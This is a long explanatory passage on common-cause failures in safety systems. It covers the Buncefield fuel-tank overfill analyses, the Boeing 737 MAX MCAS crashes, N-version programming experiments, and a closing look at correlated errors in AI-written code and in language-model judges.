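If the three alarms count as one layer, the result is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, which is twice the target. The analysis also leaves out an initiating event, since a stuck gauge can itself cause an overflow. Suppose the gauge sticks unnoticed once in ten years and the tank is filling a fifth of the time. That adds 0.02 initiating events a year. The gauge's own alarms offer no protection against these, so the switch is the only safeguard. The extra overflow frequency is therefore 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year.

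Finally, if the switch has no padlock and its lever has dropped, its PFD is 1. Overflows from the supervisor's mistakes rise to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, and the tank also overflows whenever the gauge sticks unnoticed during a fill.

| What the analyst assumes | Overflows a year | One overflow in about |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 0.000002 | 500,000 years |
| Three alarms counted as one layer | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
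| The gauge can also stick during a fill | 0.0004 | 2,500 years |
| The switch is disabled as well | 0.04 | 25 years |

The equipment is the same in every row, apart from the position of the lever in the last one.

### Safety integrity levels and proof tests

Without the switch, the tank in the example would overflow 0.04 times a year. The target is 0.0001, so the switch's PFD can be at most 0.0001 / 0.04 = 0.0025. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instruments in the process industries, sorts such requirements into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs).

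| Level | Average PFD | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

The tank in the example needs SIL 2. That rating applies to the complete protection, including the sensor, the electronics that process its signal and the valve that stops the flow. A very reliable switch does not help much if the valve jams. The standard also sets requirements for design, maintenance and staff competence, because the PFD calculation does not cover mistakes such as an installer misunderstanding what a padlock is for.

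For a device that normally sits idle, the PFD depends on how often people test it. Suppose it develops dangerous, undetected faults at a rate λ per year, and that a proof test every *T* years finds and repairs them. The chance of a fault in any one interval is about λ*T*. A fault is equally likely to arise early or late in the interval, so on average it goes undetected for half of it. The average probability that the device is out of action is therefore

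PFD ≈ λ*T* / 2

This approximation works as long as λ*T* is small. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined one company's use of it in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, written for HSE. The company put the dangerous failure rate of a float switch at 0.17 a year and tested the switch annually, which gives 0.17 × 1 / 2 = 0.085. With monthly tests the figure would be about 0.007. For a radar gauge, the same company said it tested once a year but used a one-month interval in the calculation, which made the gauge look 12 times as reliable.

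The formula assumes that a proof test finds every fault and leaves the device working. Neither assumption held at Buncefield. Suppose each test of the float switch has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving it disabled until the next test. With monthly testing, the formula gives a PFD of 0.007, which is within SIL 2. The true PFD would be about 0.11, which is too high even for SIL 1. Weekly testing would hardly lower it, because the switch would still be disabled for a tenth of the time.

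### The gauge's assumed and recorded failure rates

Analysts at British fuel depots commonly assumed that a tank gauging system fails dangerously about once a decade. That is roughly the lowest rate the standard lets a company claim for a control system not built to the standard, 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.1 a year. The rule limits how optimistic an analyst can be, but many analysts used the limit as their estimate.

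The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year, which is 500 times the rate usually assumed. The two rates are not quite comparable, because a sticking does little harm if a supervisor notices and corrects it, as happened in most of these cases. But if supervisors had missed only 1 in 100, the gauge would still have failed dangerously about once every two years, five times as often as the analysts assumed. Putting that rate into the example, with the switch disabled, gives one overflow in about eight years.

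One bad gauge does not prove that the assumed failure rate of 0.1 a year is wrong for other sites. Chambers and colleagues objected that companies gave no evidence for the rate, and noted that not every gauging system can be assumed to be that reliable. A depot could check the assumption against its own fault records. At Buncefield, that check would have been misleading, because the defect log contained none of the gauge's 14 failures.

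### What the reviewers found

In May 2008, UKOPA, the association of British onshore pipeline operators, noted that the regulator had found fundamental errors in a sample of the safety-level assessments that companies had completed since Buncefield. Chambers, Wilday and Turner, of HSE's own laboratory, gave the details in a 2009 report for HSE (RR716). They had 15 analyses from fuel storage sites and described seven of them at length.

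Many of the companies had not shown that their layers were independent. At one site, the gauge alarm and the supposedly independent high-level alarm ran through the same programmable controller. At another, the same operator had to respond to both alarms, and the reviewers concluded that the company should have dropped one of the two layers from its calculation.

Some of the lowest frequency estimates came from breaking one event into many small steps. A company that received petrol by ship estimated how often a ship would arrive with too much fuel and cause an overflow. It multiplied four deliveries a year by the chances that the paperwork was wrong, that an outside inspector missed the error, that an operator failed to monitor the transfer, and that a second operator failed to read the gauge. It then divided by nine, the number of tanks. The result was about one such event in 300 million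 years. Both operators relied on the same gauging system, so their errors were probably not independent.

Other numbers had little to do with the site. Companies copied human error rates from tables in the standard without considering how their own staff worked. One company used failure data for a different model of controller and figures that the task group had made up for a worked example. It also included two vapour and liquid detectors that it had not yet installed, which reduced its estimated chance of missing a spill from 0.75 to 0.019.

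Some companies counted a site's low staffing twice, first to claim that nobody was likely to be near an explosion, then to argue that an explosion was unlikely to kill anyone. Only one of the 15 analyses included a test of how much its conclusion would change if an input was wrong.

The total frequency of initiating events ranged from about 0.0002 a year at one site to 12 a year at another, a factor of 50,000. Part of the difference arises because some companies subtracted the errors staff would catch before calculating the total and others did so afterwards. Even so, the range is hard to explain by differences between the depots.

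Chambers and colleagues reviewed the companies' documents without visiting the sites, and they warned that some of their comments might be wrong. Some of the companies' errors made the tanks look safer, but one company assumed a gauging failure every two years, which the reviewers thought overly cautious.

Many of the final recommendations were better than the calculations behind them. Eleven of the 15 analyses proposed a new or replacement protection system with a safety integrity level (SIL), usually a system that closes a valve automatically. In one case the calculation gave a requirement of SIL 1, but the consultant recommended SIL 2. The reviewers considered this reasonable because the data were so uncertain.

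This is a serious criticism of LOPA as a way to prove that a tank is safe, because an analyst can reach almost any result by choosing the inputs. The method is more useful for finding dependencies. Companies had to write down each layer and its components, so an outside reader could notice that two alarms shared a controller. An assessment of Tank 912 itself contained a similar mistake, because it treated the ordinary gauging system as a SIL 1 protection even though that system was also the part most likely to fail.

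### The rules since 2009

The current British approach comes from HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which regulators, companies and trade unions wrote together. The standards apply in full to petrol tanks more than five metres high that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. Each tank needs overfill protection of at least SIL 1. The protection should preferably be automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The depot receiving the fuel must also be able to stop the flow without depending on people at the other end of the pipeline.

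A company can use another arrangement if an automatic shut-off would create a more serious danger elsewhere, but it has to show that the alternative reduces the risk as effectively. If the alternative relies on an operator, the company must also show that the operator will be available and able to act. HSE does not accept SIL 2 for any protection that includes a person's response.

SIL 1 is a low minimum for a system that the official investigators wanted to be of "high integrity", since it allows the system to fail up to 1 time in 10. The rules require a risk assessment to decide whether a tank needs a higher level, and most of the analyses in RR716 indicated SIL 2. But the reviewers had found many errors in this kind of analysis. The guidance sets stricter conditions for what counts as a layer, to try to prevent such errors.

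An alarm has four parts: a sensor, a device that displays or sounds the warning, a person who responds, and the equipment that makes the tank safe. In a simple analysis, it counts as an independent layer only if all four are separate from every other layer and from whatever started the accident. Buncefield's three gauge alarms would have counted as one layer at most, and as none if the accident started with a stuck gauge. Unless the whole alarm function meets the standard, the analysis cannot give it a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1.

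The guidance is equally cautious about asking one employee to check another's work. The first employee may take less care because a colleague will check it, a problem that Sagan also described in military organisations. A checker who uses the same information is likely to make the same error. If a company cannot explain why the checker would succeed where the first person failed, the guidance does not allow it to claim that the check reduces risk.

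Companies now have to proof-test every part of the overfill protection. They set the first test interval from the PFD calculation and adjust it as they learn how often the equipment fails. They must record and investigate failures, and review the consequences of changing a component before they change it. Such a review in 2004 might have led someone to ask about the padlock.

The alarms must also leave enough time for a response. HSE gives the example of a tank that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic shut-off needs two minutes to stop the flow, during which 40 cubic metres enter the tank, so the trip level is 8 centimetres below the point of overflow. The high alarm is 20 centimetres lower, which allows another five minutes. Normal filling should stop 20 centimetres below that, which gives the operator five more minutes. These margins add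 up to 240 cubic metres, or 2.4 per cent of the tank, which the depot has to leave empty at every delivery.

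## The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor, and pilots assumed to be the backup

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both aircraft a sensor gave a false reading, and software that relied on that sensor pushed the nose down until the crew lost control. Boeing had foreseen that the software might act when it should not, but expected the pilots to notice and correct the movement within seconds.

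### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the 737, because Airbus was offering a new rival to it and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so engineers mounted the engines higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, engine thrust at such angles could raise the nose further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

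Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight-control computers. It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying without the autopilot, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

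The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare its reading with the other's. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS or whether "some checking" occurred. In June 2016 another employee assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the House committee's staff that he had approved the design without knowing that MCAS depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

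### Three flights

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic in Denpasar had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one, which read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued throughout the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it, and the sequence repeated several times.

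A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem, according to the House committee. On his advice the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When the captain switched the motor back on, the movements returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. In the maintenance log he reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the moving stabiliser or the cutout switches. This incomplete entry left the fault unrepaired, according to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators.

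The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft and got the same alarms. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. MCAS lowered the nose after the crew retracted the flaps, and again five seconds after they had corrected it. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but only partly for the last few.

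On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude readings diverged. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain corrected part of the movement. After a second activation, the pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data show that they used them. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

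The Ethiopian crew had a warning that the Lion Air crew had lacked. In November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive that described the symptoms a faulty sensor could cause and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The directive did not name MCAS. It left the design unchanged and again relied on the crew to correct the fault. The Ethiopian pilots used the switches, but only after MCAS had twice put the aircraft out of trim.

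### How Boeing assessed the hazard

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer lists what could go wrong with each system and assigns each failure to a hazard class. The class determines how reliable the equipment must be. The table shows the typical effects of failures in each class and the maximum probability engineers usually allow.

| Hazard class | Typical effect | Usual ceiling per flight hour |
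|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, possibly some deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic outcome. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which helps explain why one sensor seemed enough. If it had rated the event catastrophic, it would have needed a design that stayed safe despite a bad reading from one sensor.

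The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed crews would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, correct it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

Suppose that false activations happen once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the "major" class allows, and that each one destroys the aircraft unless the pilots correct it. To keep crashes within the ceiling of one in a billion flight hours, the pilots could fail at most 1 time in 10,000. If they failed 1 time in 10, the lowest failure rate that British fuel depots may normally assume for an alarm and its operator, there would be one crash in a million flight hours, a thousand times the ceiling. Sensor faults may be rarer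 than this example assumes, but the pilots would still have to be far more reliable than the depots' rule allows.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the heavier column and the falling nose. The engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings to deal with. The crews of all three flights had them from take-off.

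This omission made the pilots look like an independent layer of protection when they were not. The false reading activated MCAS and also set off alarms that made the problem harder to identify, so the danger and the pilots' confusion had a common cause. The NTSB compares the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked their speed sensors.

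A simulator test in November 2012 had already suggested that pilots had little time to respond. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an unintended activation and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing's later internal documents give a typical reaction time of about four seconds, the same as in federal guidance. If the stabiliser moves steadily through 2.5 degrees in ten seconds, it will have moved one degree when a pilot reacts after four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot takes ten.

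Boeing repeated the test pilot's slow reaction time in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots, although at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share these documents. The slow reaction was a reason to test more pilots under more realistic conditions, although one result could not show how often crews would be slow.

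### More authority for the software

MCAS was originally designed for high speeds. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load on the aircraft in a manoeuvre) were high. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB's description of the delivered system does not include a G-force condition. The original G-force condition had provided a second check, because a failed angle-of-attack sensor would not have caused a high G-force in level flight.

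The sources differ on how thoroughly Boeing reassessed the new version. The House committee says that Boeing failed to re-evaluate it and did not analyse what single or multiple failures could do. The NTSB notes that pilots did repeat the hazard evaluation in a motion simulator and that the hazard class stayed the same. Both accounts can be true, because pilots again judged how hard it was to correct an unwanted movement, but engineers did not trace which faults could cause one. Tracing those faults would have meant considering a false reading that lasts for the whole flight. The 2.5-degree limit offers less protection against such a reading than it seems to, because it applies to each activation separately.

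Pilots did not learn of the change either. About three hours after Boeing's managers approved it, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that Boeing had just made the system more powerful, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilots' training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim.

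Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it said employees had repeatedly told regulators about the system by name and called it new. It also says it told the FAA about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff observed the revised system in flight tests. An international panel of regulators partly supports this account. It found that the FAA received information about MCAS, but in fragments that went to disconnected groups, so nobody could easily see what the whole system did. The panel also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the change.

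### The alert that did not work

The MAX's certified design included, as a standard feature, an "AOA Disagree" message that would appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. But the software enabled the message only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, so more than 80 per cent of the fleet could not show it.

Boeing tested and approved this software in July 2015 without noticing the error. It discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX began carrying passengers, and sent its supplier a problem report. It then decided to wait until 2020 and include the correction in the software for a later model, the 737-10. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as if it worked.

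Boeing told its customers that the alert did not work only after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had known for about 14 months and had delivered some 200 aircraft with the fault. Pilots had not known the alert was dead, just as Israel's commanders in 1973 had not known that their listening devices were switched off.

The FAA said that its safety regulations did not require the alert, but Boeing had to install a working one because it was part of the approved design. The alert might not have saved either flight, since it would have added one more message to the many the pilots already faced. It could have been more useful to the mechanics in Jakarta. The captain of the earlier flight reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, which have several possible causes. A message naming the angle-of-attack sensors would have given the mechanics a much better idea of which part to inspect.

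### Maintenance and crews

Some people in aviation blame the airlines as much as Boeing. Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash concluded that shortcomings in design and certification had combined with maintenance problems and pilot errors (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists nine contributing factors. The investigators also rejected photographs a mechanic had offered as evidence of his work on the sensor, because the photographs showed a different aircraft. The European Union had banned Lion Air from its airports from 2007 to 2016.

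The best evidence for this view is the flight the day before the crash, whose crew faced the same fault and landed safely. If the captain had reported everything, mechanics might have grounded the aircraft, or the next crew might have tried the cutout switches. In Ethiopia, a whistleblower accused the airline of faulty repairs and unreliable maintenance records. The captain of flight 302 had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207 hours on the 737.

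There are good replies to most of the criticism of the pilots. They were experienced. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on the 737, his first officer had more than 4,200, and the Ethiopian captain had over 5,500. Even the crew that survived, which had a third pilot free to watch, went through several activations before using the switches. Daniel Carey, then president of the union that represents American Airlines pilots, called it presumptuous to claim that pilots trained in the United States would have avoided the crashes.

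The Ethiopian accident also shows that maintenance cannot fully explain the crashes. The aircraft had no known technical problem before the flight, and the sensor reading went wrong after a normal take-off. A bad repair can explain why one sensor failed on the Lion Air aircraft, but some sensors will fail in any large fleet over many years. Both aircraft had the same design, which determined what happened after the sensor failed.

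The NTSB's report shows that the certification assumption failed on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, because none of the crews immediately used the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The NTSB added that its report did not analyse the crews' actions, so the report cannot be used to clear the pilots of error.

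Better maintenance or a faster crew response could have saved either aircraft, so maintenance and crew response were among the causes. The design mattered more, because an airline cannot prevent every sensor fault or make every crew react within four seconds, whereas Boeing could have designed the system to compare the two sensors already on the aircraft.

### The redesign and the argument over a third source

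Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. After the accidents, Boeing made the MAX's MCAS more like the KC-46 version.

| | KC-46 tanker | MAX as first delivered | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack input | At least two sensors | One sensor at a time | Two sensors, compared |
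| Activations | One | Repeated while the reading stays high | One each time the angle becomes high |
| Limit on the movement | Limited power to lower the nose | 2.5 degrees per activation | No more than pilots can counter by pulling back |
| What pilots can do | Pull back on the column to switch it off | Use the trim switches, then the cutout switches | Pull back on the column to hold the nose up, or use the switches |

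If the two sensors differ by more than a few degrees, the new software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The sensors on the accident aircraft differed by 20 and 59 degrees, far above that threshold. The other two changes cover the case where both sensors give similar wrong readings, which the comparison would miss. MCAS could then lower the nose only once, and the pilots could still hold the nose up.

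The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. It required the new software, a working disagreement alert and simulator training for pilots. European regulators followed in January 2021.

The NTSB had asked for broader changes. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring manufacturers to consider every alarm a fault could set off before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked for tested methods for checking such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. The FAA and industry had reported in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design.

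Two sensors are enough to show that one is wrong, but not which one. This matters little for MCAS, because an aircraft can do without it in ordinary flight, but it is a bigger problem for the other instruments. A faulty sensor can still set off the stick shaker, an alarm that vibrates the control column, and distort the speed and altitude readings on one side. The crew then has to work out which readings to believe while the column shakes. With a third source, the computers could reject a reading that disagreed with the other two.

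European regulators pressed for a third source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing agreed to develop a "synthetic" one, which calculates the angle from other flight data and needs no extra sensor on the nose. The FAA accepted two sensors as safe enough for the return to service. A calculated value adds software that engineers have to certify, and it is independent only if its inputs do not come from the faulty sensor. In 2013, before the accidents, a Boeing engineer had suggested a similar system, a synthetic airspeed indicator like the one on the 787, but managers refused because of the cost and the risk that it would lead to simulator training.

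In December 2022 the US Congress required the whole MAX family to have the synthetic system and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Airlines must refit their aircraft within three years of the FAA certifying the 737-10. At the end of 2025 that model was still awaiting certification, which Boeing expected in 2026.

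## An experiment: do separately written programs fail independently?

Comparing two sensors protects an aircraft against a broken sensor, but not against a mistake in the software that reads them. Running the same program on two computers does not help, because both copies contain the mistake. In the late 1970s researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write a program separately from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. By the mid-1980s two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and they disconnected the system if their results differed. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if their two programs gave different results.

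As with two detectors, the full gain in reliability comes only if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) doubted that they do, suspecting that people working separately still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to examine up to 100 radar points, check fifteen geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but could not consult each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove faults the programs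 had in common.

All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs.

To find out how many joint failures to expect, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate *p*ᵢ and calculated the probability that no program fails on a given input, *P*₀, and that exactly one does, *P*₁:

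*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

*P*more = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

With independent failures, the published failure rates imply that two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic *z* measures the gap in standard deviations:

*z* = (*K* − *nP*more) / √(*nP*more(1 − *P*more))

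Here *n* is the number of inputs and *K* is the number of joint failures. The experiment gave a *z* of 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Some pairs of programs often failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs, although the two programmers did not know each other and worked on opposite sides of the country. About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed whenever the second did.

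However, programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

Voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001.

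### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, the UCLA professor who had developed N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual and thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for different solutions. In their own experiment at UCLA, six pairs of programmers had worked in six languages from a 64-page specification. Only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before acceptance.

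Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. A voting system compares outputs, and programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs in more detail. The UCLA team had not published how often its programs failed together, so it could not claim that they failed independently. Its long specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, since the students had already tested their own work.

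The reply is convincing about independence. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). According to the reply, the group reached the same conclusion. The critics' other claim, that a stricter process would reduce joint failures, was still untested, because nobody had given the same problem to teams using different processes and compared the number of joint failures. In a study of eight programs, Leveson and a colleague had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause joint failures.

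Both sides worked with students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used. They said that N-version programming could be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless. They also thought it irresponsible to rely on the method for extreme reliability where lives were at risk.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability levels aviation demands. At the usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, an experimenter would have to run a system for about 114,000 years to expect a single failure.

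### Why some inputs defeat everyone

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt of NASA and Larry Lee explained that programmers can work without any contact and still produce programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a preprint on AI systems that write and test software, adapts this explanation to pairs of roles.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. The average of θ over all inputs is *p*, the failure rate of a typical program. On any particular input, two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

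probability that both fail = *p*² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and *p*² is too low.

Suppose programs fail at a rate of 0.001 on 99 per cent of inputs and at a rate of 0.5 on the remaining 1 per cent. The average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.00599² = 0.000036 of inputs, but the actual figure is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, about 70 times as high. That is a beta factor of about 42 per cent, even though the programs have no component, supplier or author in common.

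In this example, a vote among three programs lowers the failure rate only from 0.0060 to 0.0050, because on a hard input each program is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority. Finding a way to handle the hard inputs would reduce failures far more than adding any number of versions.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can, in principle, do better than independence. If two methods have difficulty functions θA and θB, programs written with them fail together with probability

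*p*A*p*B + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose each method has its own difficult 1 per cent of inputs and the two sets do not overlap. Each program is no more reliable than before, but the two now fail together on only 0.000011 of inputs, less than a third of the independent estimate. In practice, the designer has to find two methods with different weaknesses, and an ambiguous specification can still make both fail.

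### Programs written by AI

Hiring many programmers to solve the same problem is expensive, but an AI coding agent, a language model with tools for writing and testing code, can now write a second program cheaply. In the preprint *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five such agents running 23 models between them, and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million inputs.

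Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of these failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, which asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Using different languages and agents gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

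Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard the method as useful, because a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for 56 per cent of all failures, and discarding it would have lowered the average to about 173. The most failure-prone trios still failed 419 times, about as often as a typical program with the circle error. None of the accepted programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so on this task choosing a better agent would have helped more than voting.

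Results from a single specification are weak evidence about software in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, covers 224 programming problems and twelve models, several of them small or old. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure dropped to 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits, which are often where an engineer wants a backup.

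### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, often in panels, hoping that one judge will notice what another misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of more than 350 models, examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

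This distorts judges' scores. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would make the same mistake itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. The peer-reviewed paper *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, replacing the judges with better models will reduce their errors but make a second opinion less valuable.

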